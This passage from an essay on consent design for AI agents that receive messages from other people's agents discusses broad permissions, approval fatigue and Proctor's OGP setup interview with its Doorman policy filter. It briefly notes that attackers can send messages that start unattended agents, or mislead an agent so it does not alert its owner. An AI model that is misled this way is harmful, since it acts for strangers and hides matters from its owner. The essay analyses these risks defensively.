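A separate permission achieves little if people grant it to everybody. In Trinity, no agent can call another without permission, but *Agent Permissions* describes an "Allow All" button that permits every listed agent at once. In Thenvoi, members of an organisation become each other's contacts when they join. Many Claude Code users had approved shell commands in advance, so owners probably wouldn't be much more careful about other people's agents.

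Requiring consent, even broad consent, protects people who never give it. If 20 of 100 workshops turn on unattended runs, an attacker who writes to all of them can start agents at only those 20. This protection depends on unattended runs being off by default, so a backend that assigns Invoke automatically is a serious weakness. Broad consent also gives the owner something to withdraw if an unattended run goes wrong. For the 20 workshops that have turned on unattended runs, though, it may be hardly better than no check unless the software also limits which agents may start a run and what each may ask for.

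Asking the owner to approve every task, by contrast, could take her about as long as doing the work herself. If the supplier's agent sends ten requests a night, she has ten decisions waiting each morning. A full consent inbox could also cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic warned of with permission prompts. A standing grant for delivery dates would remove most of these decisions, and she would still approve forecasts, which need her judgement.

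### Asking during setup

Proctor's OGP gets that kind of consent when the user installs it. In a setup interview, the user says whether the agent should answer other agents by itself, whether some topics always need approval, and whether some people's agents should have more freedom. The program turns the answers into a policy, and a component called the Doorman applies it to every incoming message. For most topics, the default for a new contact is "off", so the Doorman drops the message before it reaches the agent. When rules conflict, the most specific one applies, so a rule about one contact and one topic overrides a general rule.

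Asking during the interview is more convenient than a separate switch, and the owner can see what she is deciding because the interview includes a direct question about answering other agents. With Claude Code's channels, the user also gives approval at the start, when she names a channel for the session. As with any advance approval, the owner consents before seeing any messages, but OGP lets her repeat the interview if she changes her mind.

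The policy levels themselves are less clear. Besides "off" and "deny", which sends a polite refusal, Trilogy AI describes three:

- "full" shows the owner the whole message
- "summary" shows her a shortened version
- "escalate" lets the agent answer and report only what seems important

The first two describe what the owner sees, and only the third clearly describes what the agent may do. Elsewhere in the same article, "summary" also means that the agent handles routine matters by itself. An owner who picks "summary" to get shorter messages could therefore be letting her agent reply to strangers. A separate permission is supposed to prevent this confusion between reading and acting. Under "escalate", the model decides what is important, so a message that misleads the agent may also keep it from alerting the owner.

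OGP also treats requests to relay a message to the owner differently from questions for her agent. In the sample policy, relayed messages reach her in full, even from contacts whose other messages the Doorman drops. The supplier's agent could send word that the oak is running out, and she would read it in the morning, but its request for the forecast would be dropped. A fraudster could also reach her this way, but he would have to fool a person, and his message wouldn't start an agent with access to her files.

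Proctor plans to let users change the policy in ordinary language, for example by telling the agent to handle one contact's requests on its own unless the contact asks for approval. The agent would turn the instruction into a rule. Since a model can misunderstand the instruction, the owner should see the rule, including the contacts and actions it covers, before the Doorman applies it.
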